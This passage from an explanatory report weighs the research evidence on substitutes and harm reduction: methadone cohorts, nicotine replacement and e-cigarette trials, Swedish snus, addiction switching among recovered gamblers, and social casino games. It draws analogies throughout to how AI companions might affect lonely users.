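Critics of methadone argue that it removes the pressure to quit. Some of the best evidence for this comes from the Muirhouse Medical Group, a general practice in a deprived part of Edinburgh. From 1980 it recruited 794 patients who had injected drugs, mostly heroin. Kimber, Copeland and colleagues (2010), in *Survival and cessation in injecting drug users*, followed up 655 of them through medical records, death registers and interviews. They counted people as having stopped only after at least five years without injecting.

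Each additional year of treatment was associated with a 13% lower hazard of dying before stopping injecting. A hazard is the rate at which an event happens among people who have not yet had it. Kimber and colleagues estimated that, among typical patients without HIV, a quarter of those who never had treatment would die within 25 years of their first injection, compared with 6% of those who had more than five years of treatment.

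However, people who had more treatment injected for longer. The median was 20 years for those with more than five years of treatment and five years for those with none. Nearly 30% of the untreated group stopped within a year. People injected less often while on treatment, on 157 days a year compared with 273 off it. But among those who eventually stopped, people who had been treated had injected on more days in total (1,469, compared with 878 for the untreated), although this difference could be due to chance.

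One explanation is that methadone prolongs injecting. Another is confounding by indication, in which a remedy looks harmful because people in a worse state are more likely to get it. Suppose one man has a mild habit, never sees a doctor about it, and has a 40% chance of stopping in any year. Another man is severely dependent and spends most years on methadone. His chance of stopping in a year is 10% without methadone and 17% with it. Methadone helps him stop, but even with it he is less than half as likely to stop as the untreated man.

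Kimber and colleagues answered this objection by arguing that if the untreated patients had been less dependent, they should also have been less likely to die, but they were more likely to. This reply is not decisive, because methadone might protect severely dependent people so well that they outlive less dependent people who go without it. People who inject for decades also have more time to accumulate years of treatment, which could account for part of the gap between five and 20 years. Similarly, people who die young have little time to accumulate treatment, which could make it look better for survival than it is.

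Xia, Seaman and colleagues (2015), in *Factors affecting repeated cessations of injecting drug use and relapses*, returned to the same cohort and separated the two kinds of comparison. They used interviews with 405 surviving patients, who recalled year by year when they had injected and whether they had paused for three months or more. In simplified form, the model was:

log hazard of stopping = baseline + *B* × *s* + *W* × (*t* − *s*) + other factors

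Here *s* is the share of the whole follow-up that a person spent on treatment, and *t* is 1 when the person is on treatment and 0 when not. *B* measures the difference between people who are always on treatment and people who never are. *W* is the within-person effect, which compares the same person at times on and off treatment. The results below are *B* and *W* converted to hazard ratios, where a ratio above 1 means the event is more likely on treatment.

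| Event | Same person, on against off treatment | Different people, always against never on treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping injecting | 1.71 | 0.73 |
| Relapsing | 0.81 | 1.67 |

The same people were 71% more likely to stop at any given time when on treatment than when off it. But people who spent more time on treatment were slower to stop and quicker to relapse than other people. Xia and colleagues conclude that doctors were probably prescribing more to those who found it hardest to quit. In the table, the 95% confidence interval for 1.71 runs from 1.40 to 2.09, but the interval for 0.73 includes 1 (no difference), and the evidence that treatment prevented relapse was weak.

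These results are compatible with Kimber and colleagues' findings because the two papers measure different things. A three-month pause is much easier to achieve than five years without injecting. Xia and colleagues estimate that 59% of people relapsed within five years of first stopping. Methadone could help people pause more often without helping more of them stop for good.

Xia and colleagues also had to leave out patients who had died, including 223 who died before the interviews, and treatment may have affected those patients differently. Their exclusion is probably not the main reason for the disagreement, because Kimber and colleagues found the same link between treatment and longer injecting when they looked only at survivors they had interviewed.

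Within-person comparisons can also mislead, because people may start treatment when they have already decided to quit. Some of the 71% increase would then be due to that decision. Xia and colleagues could not account for such changes, or for time in prison. The two papers give little support to the claim that methadone turns five years of injecting into 20, but they also do not establish whether it helps people stop permanently. In the break-even rule for companions, the share who recover with the substitute (*q*) could therefore be higher or lower than the share who recover without it (*p*).

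Research on AI companions has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues linked intense use to lower well-being by comparing different people. Following the same users through months of heavier and lighter use would be more informative, but the timing of use could still bias the results, probably in the opposite direction from the methadone studies. Drug users may start treatment when they are ready to improve, while lonely people may talk to a chatbot more when things are getting worse.

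### Methadone outside the clinic

Total harm includes harm to people who were never patients. Some patients sell or give away their methadone (diversion), and a dose that keeps a tolerant patient comfortable can kill someone who doesn't normally take opioids. Sordo and colleagues did not count deaths from methadone or buprenorphine bought on the street, so their death rates leave out this harm.

Sordo and colleagues found 24.9 fewer deaths per 1,000 person-years in methadone treatment than out of it. If treatment caused the whole difference, diverted methadone would have to kill about 25 other people a year for every 1,000 patients to cancel the benefit. If treatment caused only a third of it, the number would be about eight. Overdoses of all kinds killed 2.6 per 1,000 patients a year during treatment, so even eight deaths would be about three times the patients' own overdose rate. That many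 deaths from diversion seems unlikely where pharmacists supervise doses, but a careless programme that hands out large take-home supplies could come closer.

Diverted methadone does not always add to harm, because some buyers already depend on heroin and use street methadone to avoid withdrawal. For them it may still replace something more dangerous. The deaths that count most against a programme are those of people who would otherwise have taken no opioids. Companion apps have no diversion problem only because almost anyone can download one without a clinic deciding whether they need it.

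### Stable dependence or abstinence

When Kimber and colleagues interviewed the Edinburgh patients, 165 had gone at least five years without injecting. Of these, 106 were still on a substitute, so whether they had recovered depends on whether recovery requires stopping the substitute too.

Supporters of maintenance would say that many patients still taking methadone had recovered. These patients had stopped injecting, so they no longer risked infection from shared needles, and a doctor knew what was in their daily dose. If they had to give up methadone to count as recovered, some would relapse with reduced tolerance and die. Kimber and colleagues argue that guidelines that insist on a complete end to injecting, or withhold treatment from people who still inject, are likely to increase deaths.

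Some doctors in British Columbia have gone further and prescribed pharmaceutical opioids simply as a safer alternative to the street supply. *Effect of Risk Mitigation Guidance opioid and stimulant dispensations on mortality*, a summary from the NHS pharmacy service SPS, reports that people who received these opioids had a 61% lower hazard of death in the following week. The comparison was not randomised. It also covers only a week at a time, so it can't show whether people stayed dependent for longer.

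Long-term patients can live long enough to die of causes other than opioids. In *Characteristics and comorbidities of patients on opioid agonist therapy in Switzerland*, about 16 patients per 1,000 died each year, mostly of physical illness rather than directly of opioids. Schwarz, Anzenberger and colleagues (2026) note in *Mortality and Causes of Death* that patients across Europe are getting older, and that heart, lung and liver disease cause a growing proportion of their deaths. A programme that only prevents overdoses will increasingly fail to meet these patients' needs.

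Those who define recovery as abstinence object that a maintenance patient is still dependent. The patient must keep collecting a drug, plan holidays around it, and face withdrawal if the supply stops. Survival is also a low standard for judging methadone. Of the 432 people interviewed in Edinburgh, 52% had a poor health-related quality of life and 48% were anxious. Those who had stopped injecting long-term did only slightly better, at 50% and 43%. These figures show that many problems remained, but not that methadone caused them, since poverty, illness and years of heroin use could all have done so.

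Maintenance is difficult to compare fairly with abstinence programmes. Mattick and colleagues report that people assigned to drug-free treatment tend to drop out of trials. Long-term studies lose people too. MacKenzie, Smith and colleagues (2023, *Substance use, risk behaviours and well-being*) recruited 145 people from an abstinence-based rehabilitation programme in Edinburgh and followed up 87 of them after four years. If people who relapse are harder to find, studies like this will make abstinence programmes look more successful than they are.

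The best policy may differ between patients. In interviews analysed by Xia and colleagues, people who had gone more than two years without injecting relapsed at a tenth of the rate of people who had just stopped, and people over 35 relapsed at about 55% of the rate of those aged 20 to 25. A slow taper is probably less risky for a middle-aged patient who stopped injecting years ago than for a 22-year-old who stopped last month. Neither has to taper, and the older patient may reasonably prefer a daily dose to even a small risk of relapse.

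## Did nicotine replacement and e-cigarettes lower total harm?

Nicotine patches and gum help a few more smokers in every hundred to quit, and most people who quit with them later stop using them too. E-cigarettes help more smokers quit than patches and gum do, but most of those who succeed are still vaping a year later. Both approaches very probably lower harm among people who already smoke. The effect on a whole population is harder to judge, because e-cigarettes are on open sale and many teenagers get hold of them, including some who would never have smoked.

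### Nicotine without the smoke

Smokers depend on nicotine, but the tar, carbon monoxide and many other toxic chemicals in tobacco smoke cause most of the cancer, lung disease and heart disease that result from smoking. Nicotine replacement therapy supplies nicotine without the smoke, through patches, gum, lozenges, inhalators or sprays. E-cigarettes heat a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into a vapour that the user inhales.

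A cigarette delivers nicotine to the brain within seconds, so each puff brings quick relief and strengthens the habit. A patch releases nicotine slowly through the skin. Gum, lozenges and sprays work faster than patches but more slowly than cigarettes, according to Cochrane's *Can nicotine replacement therapy (NRT) help people quit smoking?* (Cochrane is an international network of researchers who pool the results of medical trials.)

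The faster products are also harder to give up. *Dependence potential of nicotine replacement treatments* (2007) followed 1,518 patients of a London smokers' clinic for a year. Long-term use ranged from 2% for the patch to 13% for the nasal spray, and was more common among people who had been more dependent on cigarettes. Charging for the products made no significant difference to long-term use. Methadone's slow action gives it a similar advantage over heroin.

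### Quitters per hundred

Two Cochrane reviews give the best estimates of how many people quit with each product. *How effective are medications and e-cigarettes for quitting smoking* (2023) combined 319 trials with 157,179 smokers. *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking*, updated in August 2026, covers 80 trials with 29,861 smokers. The table shows how many in every 100 people stopped smoking for at least six months.

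| Aid | 2023 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| No product (some had counselling or a placebo) | 6 | 5 |
| Patch alone | 8 | – |
| One other form of nicotine replacement alone | 9 | – |
| Nicotine replacement of any kind | – | 6 |
| E-cigarette without nicotine | – | 6 |
| E-cigarette with nicotine | 10–19 | 8–10 |

The two columns come from different sets of trials, so comparing products within a column is safer than comparing them across columns. In the 2023 review, people who combined a patch with a faster product, such as gum, also quit at rates close to those of e-cigarette users. Cochrane is confident that e-cigarettes work better than nicotine replacement, but less sure how much better they are than no support, because people in the trials comparing e-cigarettes with no support knew what they were getting.

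Even with the best of these products, more than 80 of every 100 smokers did not quit.

### Patches and gum against e-cigarettes

*A Randomized Trial of E-Cigarettes versus Nicotine-Replacement Therapy* (Hajek, Phillips-Waller and Przulj, 2019) compared the two substitutes among 886 adults at free stop-smoking services in England. The typical participant was 41 and smoked 15 cigarettes a day, and none strongly preferred either product.

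One group chose from the full range of nicotine replacement products and received up to three months' supply. Staff encouraged them to combine products, and 88% did. The other group received a refillable e-cigarette and one bottle of liquid, and then had to buy their own liquid, in whatever strength and flavour they liked. Everyone could attend weekly one-to-one sessions for at least four weeks.

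To count as abstinent, participants had to report smoking no more than five cigarettes from two weeks after their quit date until the end of the year, and then pass a breath test for carbon monoxide. Hajek and colleagues counted anyone who dropped out as still smoking.

| After one year | E-cigarettes | Nicotine replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Had quit smoking | 79 of 438 (18.0%) | 44 of 446 (9.9%) |
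| Quitters still using the product they were assigned | 63 of 79 (80%) | 4 of 44 (9%) |
| All participants still using it | 173 (39.5%) | 19 (4.3%) |

For every 12 people who received an e-cigarette instead of nicotine replacement, one more quit.

Participants found both products less satisfying than cigarettes, but they rated e-cigarettes as more satisfying and more helpful than nicotine replacement. Over the first four weeks, 53% of the e-cigarette group used their product every day, compared with 10% of the nicotine replacement group. Among those who had stopped smoking, people who were vaping had weaker urges to smoke. The more satisfying substitute led to both more quitting and more continued use, probably because people who like a product enough to choose it over cigarettes are also slow to give it up.

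The trial may exaggerate both differences. Nicotine replacement came as a three-month course, while nobody told the vapers when to stop, so some of the gap between 80% and 9% may be due to the instructions and the supply. Three-quarters of the participants had also tried nicotine replacement before, whereas only about four in ten had tried e-cigarettes, so many in the nicotine replacement group received a treatment that had already failed them.

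Nicotine may not be the only thing that makes vaping satisfying. The Canadian E3 trial, reported in *The Effect of 12-Week e-Cigarette Use on Smoking Abstinence at 1 Year*, gave smokers counselling alone or with either nicotine or nicotine-free e-cigarettes. A year later, 9.9% of those given counselling alone had not smoked in the past week, compared with 23.6% of those also given nicotine e-cigarettes and 19.7% of those given nicotine-free ones. Holding something and puffing on it may account for part of the benefit, though the trial was too small to rule out a substantial extra benefit from nicotine.

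### Nicotine replacement outside trials

Few people stay on nicotine replacement for long. Shahab, Dobbie and colleagues (2016), in *Prevalence and Impact of Long-term Use of Nicotine Replacement Therapy*, followed clients of English stop-smoking services who had been off cigarettes four weeks after their quit date. Of those who had used nicotine replacement, about one in five used it for longer than the standard 12 weeks, but only 6% were still using it after a year. Among people who had stayed off cigarettes, 9.5% were still using it, compared with under 4% of those who had relapsed. Long-term users were therefore mostly people for whom the treatment had worked, and they resemble stable methadone patients.

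In trials, nicotine replacement raises the chance of quitting by 50% to 60%, with or without counselling, but it is less clear how much it helps people who buy it in a shop. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of Popular Smoking Cessation Aids in England*, used surveys of 25,094 people who had tried to quit in the past year. They calculated odds ratios, which compare the odds of success for people who used an aid with those for people who did not. A ratio above 1 means that people who used the aid had higher odds of success.

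| Aid | Allowing only for other aids used | Also allowing for dependence and other differences |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine replacement bought over the counter | 0.70 | 1.03 |
| Nicotine replacement on prescription | 0.82 | 1.33 |
| E-cigarettes | 1.51 | 1.95 |

In the first column, nicotine replacement seems to make quitting harder. The second column suggests this is mostly confounding by indication, as in the Edinburgh methadone studies, because smokers who struggle to quit are more likely to seek help. After Jackson and colleagues adjusted for this, prescribed products seemed to help and shop-bought ones seemed to make no difference. If the survey measured dependence imperfectly, shop-bought products may help a little too. *Health‐care interventions to promote and assist tobacco cessation* cites two multinational studies that followed smokers over time, adjusted for similar differences,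 and found benefits about as large as those in trials.

*If I'd Known …* suggests that many people who treat themselves also use too little of the products or stop before the recommended eight weeks. Trials may overstate the benefit. *The Global Research Neglect of Unassisted Smoking Cessation* points out that trial participants get free products and attention from researchers, whom they may want to please. Few placebo-controlled trials checked whether participants could guess which treatment they had, but in 71% of the trials that checked, participants could.

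Trials of AI companions can have the same problem. Someone who uses a chatbot for three weeks while researchers check on them may do better than someone who uses one on their own.

### Dual use

Many people use a substitute alongside the original rather than in place of it. Of the 173 people in the e-cigarette group who were still vaping after a year, only 63 had met the trial's standard for quitting. Some of the other 110 had stopped smoking later in the year, but many were probably still smoking as well as vaping.

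Dual use lowers harm if people smoke much less, but the trial found only modest reductions. Among participants who had not quit by the second half of the year, 12.8% of the e-cigarette group and 7.4% of the nicotine replacement group had cut their smoking by at least half, confirmed by a breath test. Even light smokers have a large share of heavy smokers' added risk of heart disease, so cutting down helps less than one might expect.

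It matters more whether dual use leads to quitting or delays it. A smoker who vapes at work and smokes at home may be on the way to giving up cigarettes, or vaping may make it easier to keep smoking. The evidence on nicotine replacement is fairly reassuring. Shahab and colleagues cite trials and population studies in which smokers who used it while cutting down became more likely to quit. In their own saliva tests, relapsed smokers who used nicotine replacement took in no more nicotine than those who did not, which suggests that it replaced some of the nicotine from cigarettes. However, only 16 of the dual users gave samples at the end of the year.

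Whether e-cigarettes lower total harm probably depends on why people vape. Smokers who join trials want to quit, and e-cigarettes help them do so. In the New Zealand purchasing experiment, which did not select people for wanting to quit, having e-cigarettes available reduced the share who said they would stop if cigarettes doubled in price. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than a breath test, but trials of people who want to quit don't measure the effect on people who don't.

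With AI companions, by contrast, dual use is the better outcome, and it is complete switching that would be worrying.

### Young people who never smoked

In early 2025, 23,630 US middle and high school students answered the National Youth Tobacco Survey. Seaman Jones, Cordova and Hoffmeyer (2026), in *E-Cigarette and Nicotine Pouch Use Among Youth, United States, 2025*, estimate from it that 5.2% of students, or about 1.4 million, had vaped in the past 30 days and 1.7% had used nicotine pouches, small sachets held in the mouth. Only 36% of the schools approached took part, so the true figures could differ somewhat.

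Stanton Glantz, a long-standing critic of the tobacco industry, analysed the same survey in *Pediatrics publishes 2025 NYTS results that highlight problems with FDA’s permissive policy* (2026). He reports that the share of students using any tobacco product, including e-cigarettes, kept falling, to 7.2%. But use of pouches had doubled since 2021, and the share of vapers who vaped daily had risen from 9.4% in 2014 to 35.4%. Seaman Jones and colleagues put daily use at 27.5% of vapers, perhaps because they defined it differently.

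The rise in the share of vapers who vape daily may be a sign of growing addiction, as Glantz believes, but the share would also rise if casual vapers stopped and daily vapers did not. The number of daily vapers among all students is a better guide to dependence. It was about 390,000, or 1.4% of students, based on figures from Seaman Jones and colleagues.

According to the gateway hypothesis, vaping leads some young people to smoke by getting them used to nicotine and to inhaling it. Studies that follow teenagers over time generally find that those who vape are more likely to start smoking later. Another explanation, the common-liability hypothesis, is that the same influences, such as a taste for risk or having friends and parents who smoke, lead teenagers to both vape and smoke.

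An invented example shows how strongly common liability alone could link vaping to later smoking. Suppose that 20 of every 100 teenagers are drawn to risk. Half of them vape, and a quarter of them later smoke, whether or not they vape. Of the other 80, 5% vape and 2% later smoke, again regardless of vaping. About 18% of the teenagers who vape will later smoke, compared with under 5% of those who don't, even though vaping caused none of the smoking.

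Researchers try to separate the two explanations by comparing teenagers with similar backgrounds and temperaments. This usually weakens the link without removing it. The remaining link could be due to a gateway effect, differences that nobody measured, or both.

National trends limit how large the gateway effect can be. Goodlede's *U.S. youth smoking hits historic low of 1.4%* reports that smoking among Americans aged 11 to 18 fell from 36% in 1997 to 1.4% in 2025. The 1997 figure probably comes from a different survey that covered only high school students, so the real fall was smaller, but still very large. E-cigarettes have been the most common tobacco product among students since 2014. If they were leading large numbers of students to smoke, it is hard to see how so few would be smoking now. A smaller effect is still possible, as is one that appears after people leave school. The trend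 also doesn't prove that vaping caused the fall, since youth smoking was already falling before e-cigarettes became popular.

A widely cited British estimate is that vaping carries no more than about 5% of the risk of smoking. On a rough calculation using the 5% figure, 5.2% of students vaping does as much harm as 0.26% of them smoking, or about one student in 400. Vaping would therefore lower total harm among students only if it kept more than one in 400 of them from smoking, after subtracting any who took up smoking because they vaped (a gateway effect). We can't tell from the survey whether it did, because nobody knows how many of today's vapers would have smoked without e-cigarettes. The calculation also leaves out dependence on nicotine and the harm that nicotine can do to a developing brain.

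### Snus in Sweden

Sweden has a longer record of how a substitute can affect a whole population. Swedish men have widely used snus, a moist tobacco held under the lip, for decades. The European Union bans its sale in every other member state. About one Swedish adult in 20 smokes daily, the lowest rate in the EU, and Swedish men have long had some of the lowest death rates from lung cancer in Europe.

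Many Swedish men still use nicotine, with about one in five using snus every day. But if snus carries 5% of the risk of smoking, a country where 20% of men use snus and 5% smoke would have only as much harm from tobacco among men as one where 6% smoke and none use snus.

Taxes, smoking bans and changing attitudes probably explain part of Sweden's low smoking rate, because smoking also fell among women, who used little snus until recently. Lung cancer deaths among Swedish women have been closer to the European average than those among Swedish men. This suggests that snus protected the men, but men and women also differ in other ways, including how much earlier generations smoked.

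### What researchers still dispute

Supporters and critics of tobacco harm reduction agree that smoking is far more dangerous than nicotine replacement. They disagree mostly about e-cigarettes and other products on open sale.

Critics doubt that e-cigarettes help people quit in ordinary life. *Role of e-cigarettes and pharmacotherapy during attempts to quit cigarette smoking* followed 2,443 American daily smokers who had tried to quit, and compared similar people who had used different methods. About 10% had been off cigarettes for at least a year, whether they had used e-cigarettes, medication or nothing. *Toxicity and Appeal of Flavoured E-Cigarettes and Flavour Ban Outcomes* cites two 2021 reviews of observational studies that also found no link between vaping and quitting. In E3, vapers were more likely to be off cigarettes at the end of the year, but fewer than 4% of any group had stayed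 off them throughout.

Supporters can reply that the American results are compatible with the trials. The estimated difference between e-cigarettes and no aid ranged from 4 fewer quitters per 100 to 6 more, which includes Cochrane's estimate of 3 to 5 more. The data also come from 2013 to 2016, when many e-cigarettes delivered less nicotine than later ones. In England, where Jackson and colleagues found a strong link with quitting, smokers used e-cigarettes in 40.2% of attempts to quit in 2023–2024 and prescribed nicotine replacement in only 4.5%. If Cochrane's figures apply there, e-cigarettes produce about 12 to 20 extra quitters per 1,000 attempts overall, and prescribed nicotine replacement about one. The trials are better evidence that e-cigarettes can help, but it is less certain how often they help people who buy them without support.

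The long-term risk of vaping is also uncertain, because few people have vaped for more than about 15 years. The Hospitalist's *Long-term safety unclear* reports that an editorial published with Hajek and colleagues' trial called its short-term safety data "reassuring" but drew attention to the 80% who were still vaping. Hajek and colleagues accept that long-term vaping may carry unknown risks, but suggest it may also protect heavy smokers from relapse.

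Per 100 people, the trial's e-cigarette group had 8.1 fewer smokers than the other group and 39.5 people still vaping. Even if vaping adds its full harm for people who also smoke, and nobody in the other group vaped, e-cigarettes would still lower total harm as long as vaping carried less than about a fifth of the risk of smoking (8.1/39.5). That threshold is four times the British estimate, which leaves a lot of room for error. But the calculation covers only adult smokers who wanted to quit, so it cannot justify selling e-cigarettes to everyone.

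The interests of these adults and teenagers conflict over flavours. Almost 90% of the students who vaped used flavours other than tobacco, mostly fruit, sweets and mint. Glantz wants comprehensive flavour bans and higher taxes, and opposes the US Food and Drug Administration's policy of authorising some flavoured e-cigarettes, a policy that ABC News' *How parents can talk to their kids about vaping* (2026) also reports. But Hajek and colleagues encouraged participants to try different flavours, which may have helped some switch. The trial did not test flavours separately, so it doesn't show how many fewer people would quit smoking if flavours were banned.

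Finally, the two sides disagree about whether dependence on nicotine is itself a serious harm, and the answer determines which treatment did better in the trial. E-cigarettes clearly helped more people stop smoking, 79 compared with 44, but nicotine replacement left more people free of nicotine. At most 16 people in the e-cigarette group had given up both cigarettes and vaping. In the other group, at least 31 had given up cigarettes and were using neither e-cigarettes nor nicotine replacement. That count excludes the four quitters who were still on nicotine replacement and the nine who had taken up e-cigarettes.

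## What happens when one compulsive behaviour replaces another?

People who recover from an addiction are less likely to develop a new one than people who stay addicted, so the common belief that addicts swap one habit for another is mostly wrong. Some do, though, and the new habit can both help and harm them. Free games that imitate gambling seem to keep some gamblers out of casinos and lead others back to them. Lonely people had substitutes for company before chatbots, such as photographs and favourite television programmes. These gave comfort in experiments, but the experiments were too short to show what happened to people's social lives.

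### Why behaviours are harder to replace than drugs

A doctor can measure methadone in milligrams, raise the dose until the patient stops craving heroin, and later taper it. Behaviours have no equivalent unit. An hour at a slot machine and an hour choosing lottery numbers are both gambling, but the slot machine takes hundreds of bets in that time. Minutes of use are likewise a poor measure of an AI companion's dose, since one person may spend an hour planning a holiday with it and another an hour asking whether it loves them.

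A substitute behaviour also tends to share cues with the original. A cue is a sight, sound or situation that triggers craving because a person has learned to associate it with the habit. Methadone treatment removes the needle and much of the routine around it, whereas social casino games, free online imitations of casino games, keep the routine. *The Social Casino Gaming-Gambling Link* (Hollingshead, Kim and colleagues, 2016) describes how some even reproduce the sound of coins dropping into a metal pan. Shared cues can also be useful, as the E3 trial suggested that holding and puffing on an e-cigarette may itself help smokers quit. A close resemblance can make a substitute satisfying enough to use, but it can also keep reminding people of the old habit.

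Most compulsive behaviours have no agreed substitute, so people find their own. *Substitute Behaviors following Residential Substance Use Treatment in the Western Cape* lists what 50 South Africans had taken up in place of drugs after treatment. The most common substitutes were love and relationships (24 people), followed by caffeine (11), eating (9), and exercise and cigarettes (8 each). Several of these can be good for a person or can take over their life, and the counts don't show which happened. *Narcotics Anonymous attendees’ perceptions and experiences of substitute behaviors* reports that members of the self-help group thought substitutes could lower harm, but that even apparently healthy ones could threaten recovery.

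### Do people switch addictions?

In 2008 the health researchers Steve Sussman and David Black warned that people who give up one addiction may take up another that serves the same purpose. The reasoning is that an addiction is often a way of coping with another problem. A man who drinks because he is anxious will still be anxious after he stops, and he may start gambling instead. If this switching-addictions hypothesis is right, recovery from one addiction should raise the risk of another.

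Carlos Blanco and colleagues tested the hypothesis in 2014 using a national survey that interviewed American adults in 2001–2002 and again about three years later. Among people who had a substance use disorder at the first interview, they compared those who had since recovered from one with those who had not. By the second interview, 13% of those who had recovered had developed a new substance use disorder, compared with 27% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, the recovered group still had less than half the risk, according to Fox News' *Former addicts may be at lower risk of new addictions*. New disorders were most common among young, unmarried men who also had psychiatric problems.

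This does not prove that recovery protects people. Those who recovered may already have had milder problems or more support, and statistical adjustment cannot account for all such differences. The study also covered only alcohol and other drugs, so someone who stopped drinking and began to gamble compulsively would have counted as a success. But if recovery normally led to switching, the people who recovered would probably have had more new disorders than they did.

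Other research has found similar results. Kim, Hodgins and colleagues (2021) reviewed 96 studies of what happens to people's other addictions during recovery. Of the 68 that ran statistical tests, 36 found that other addictions tended to decrease (concurrent recovery) and 12 found that they tended to increase. The review counted statistically significant results, giving small studies the same weight as large ones. Clinicians may still think switching is common, because patients who switch to another addiction are more likely to return for treatment than those who recover completely.

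Other addictive behaviours can decrease on average while increasing in many people. *Component Model of Addiction Treatment* cites a study of people who had recovered from cannabis problems. Other addictive behaviours had increased in 26% of them and decreased in 39%, while another 21% had increased some and decreased others. Nearly half had therefore increased at least one other addictive behaviour, though more had reduced at least one.

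### Substitution among recovered gamblers

Gambling is a useful test of substitution because it is a behaviour and has an agreed diagnosis. Early results conflicted. In one study, only four people (about 5%) reported new substance use in the year after they sought treatment for gambling. In another, younger adults who gambled less tended to drink more and spend more time on computers. Kim (2020), in *Addiction Substitution and Concurrent Recovery in Gambling Disorder*, looked for patterns in how people's gambling and other addictions changed together. The most common of the six patterns was concurrent recovery, and none was substitution.

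*Addiction substitution and concurrent recovery in gambling disorder* (Kim, McGrath and Hodgins, 2023) reports on interviews with 185 North Americans who had recovered from gambling disorder. At least 38 (about one in five) had developed another addiction during or after their recovery, most often to eating, the internet, smartphones or alcohol. Another 24 had become addicted to gambling after giving up a different addiction.

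Nearly half of those who had switched said the new habit helped them cope with problems such as boredom or low mood. About 70% said it had helped them overcome gambling, most often by distracting them, and 65% said it had harmed them, most often physically. At least a third must therefore have been both helped and harmed, so substitution was neither a simple success nor a simple failure for them.

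These figures make substitutes look more helpful than they are, because the interviews included only people who had recovered. Anyone whose new habit had led them back to gambling was missing. The definition of a behavioural addiction was also broad, since a participant needed to meet only one of five criteria, and one of these was using the behaviour to improve a bad mood more often than not. Many novel readers and many contented users of AI companions would count as addicted by that standard.

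People whose addictions decreased together often said the habits had been connected. People who drank in casinos, for example, drank less once they stopped going. Lonely people may have connected habits too. If someone scrolls, drinks and talks to a chatbot because their evenings are empty, joining a choir could reduce all three, while giving up only the chatbot might leave more time for scrolling and drinking.

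### Social casino games

Social casino games are the closest thing to a low-harm substitute for gambling that anyone can get. Players bet free credits on poker, slot machines or roulette and can win only more credits, so someone who never pays cannot lose money. Companies profit from the few players who buy extra credits. Researchers disagree about whether the games recruit new gamblers by making gambling seem normal or give existing gamblers a harmless outlet. *An Examination of the Relationship Between Social Casino Gaming and Gambling* (Wohl, Salmon and colleagues, 2017) reviews the case for each.

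Gainsbury, Russell and colleagues (2016), in *Migration from social casino games to gambling*, surveyed 521 Australian adults who had played social casino games in the past year. About 91% of them also gambled. Most players (71.2%) said the games had made no difference to how much they gambled, and 9.6% said they gambled more. Players could also answer that they gambled less, and the remaining 19% or so seem to have chosen that answer.

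So twice as many people gambled less because of the games as gambled more. But 19.4% of players said they had gambled for money as a direct result of playing, and many of these had gambling problems. The figures from Gainsbury and colleagues imply that just over half of the problem gamblers in the survey had done this, compared with about 8% of the gamblers with no problem. If the heaviest gamblers suffer most of the harm from gambling, as MacCoun and Martin found with cocaine, a few large increases in gambling could do more harm than many small reductions prevent.

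Men, younger people, frequent players and those who paid for credits were more likely to have gambled because of a game. The most common reason was to win real money, which the substitute game does not offer.

Hollingshead and colleagues asked whether the effect depends on why people play. They recruited 140 online workers, from the United States and elsewhere, who had moderate or severe gambling problems and also played social casino games. Participants rated how the games had changed their gambling, from −3 (decreased) to 3 (increased). The average was 0.12, or almost no change. The table shows how strongly each motive for playing correlated with that rating, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

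| Reason for playing | Correlation with change in gambling |
|---|---|
| To reduce the urge to gamble | −0.31 |
| To build skill | 0.30 |
| To be sociable | 0.18 |
| To cope with worries or a bad mood | 0.08 |
| For fun | 0.08 |

People who played the games to resist gambling said they gambled less, while those who played to practise said they gambled more. The researchers had expected sociable players to gamble less, because the games would give them the company that others seek in casinos, but these players gambled more.

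These correlations are modest, and the largest is partly a result of how the questions were worded. The scale for "reducing the urge to gamble" included, for example, a statement that playing seemed to reduce the person's craving. People who agree with this have already reported that the game works, so they are likely to report gambling less too. The survey also took place at a single point in time and relied on people to judge what had caused their own behaviour.

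### Do the games recruit new gamblers?

*Do Social Casino Gamers Migrate to Online Gambling?* (Kim, Wohl and colleagues, 2014) followed American players of these games who had never gambled online. Six months later, 26 of the 99 who answered the follow-up survey had started gambling online. Buying credits in a game was the only predictor. Players who had bought them had about eight times the odds of starting, with a plausible range of two to 34 times. Paying for credits may make it easier to spend money on real bets, or people already inclined to gamble may be more likely to buy credits.

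The 26% figure is very uncertain because 310 of the study's 409 original players are missing from the result. The true share could be anywhere from about 6%, if none of the missing players had gambled online, to 82%, if all of them had. The study also had no comparison group, so we cannot tell how many similar people would have started gambling online without the games. The same problem affects a study of players aged 14 to 18, described by Hollingshead, Kim and colleagues (2022), in which about 30% had moved on to gambling within a year, since many people first gamble in their late teens anyway. The gateway hypothesis about vaping and smoking faces the same difficulty.

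Experiments offer better evidence that the games could increase gambling by paying out more generously than real ones, as many free games do. In one study, nearly 40% of the free gambling sites examined had slot machines that returned more than players staked, which no real casino could afford. In another, researchers gave people a free casino game with either a normal or an inflated payout rate. Those with the inflated rate placed higher bets when they gambled afterwards, probably because they thought they had become good at it. An AI companion that is always patient and interested could likewise give a user false expectations of other people. But the result would likely be different, since a person who finds friends disappointing by comparison may go back to the chatbot.

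The companies that run the games have little reason to stop players from moving on to gambling for real money. Gambling firms own many of the largest games, and more than half of the players Gainsbury and colleagues surveyed agreed that operators encouraged them to try it. A company that sells AI companions has the opposite incentive, because it earns nothing when a user moves on to human company.

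A casino game succeeds as a substitute when it satisfies the urge for real gambling and fails when it serves as practice for it, but with AI companions, practice that leads to human company is the better outcome. If motives matter for companions as they seem to for casino games, users who want to practise are the most likely to find human company.

### Photographs, television and other stand-ins for company

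Zhang applies the term "social snack" to AI companions. The term comes from 2005 work by the psychologists Wendi Gardner, Cynthia Pickett and Megan Knowles, who compared the need to belong with hunger. When people cannot get enough human contact, they may snack by looking at a photograph of a friend, rereading an old letter or daydreaming about someone they love. Such a snack reminds them of a relationship they already have. In one of the psychologists' experiments, people recalled being rejected, and those with a picture of a friend in front of them felt less bad than those with a picture of a celebrity.

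An isolated person may have no real relationship to be reminded of. Social surrogacy, an idea Jaye Derrick, Shira Gabriel and Kurt Hugenberg proposed in 2009, fits this person better. A social surrogate provides a feeling of belonging without a real relationship, as the characters in a favourite television programme can for a regular viewer. AI companions are more like surrogates than reminders of real relationships, because the user's relationship is with the chatbot itself.

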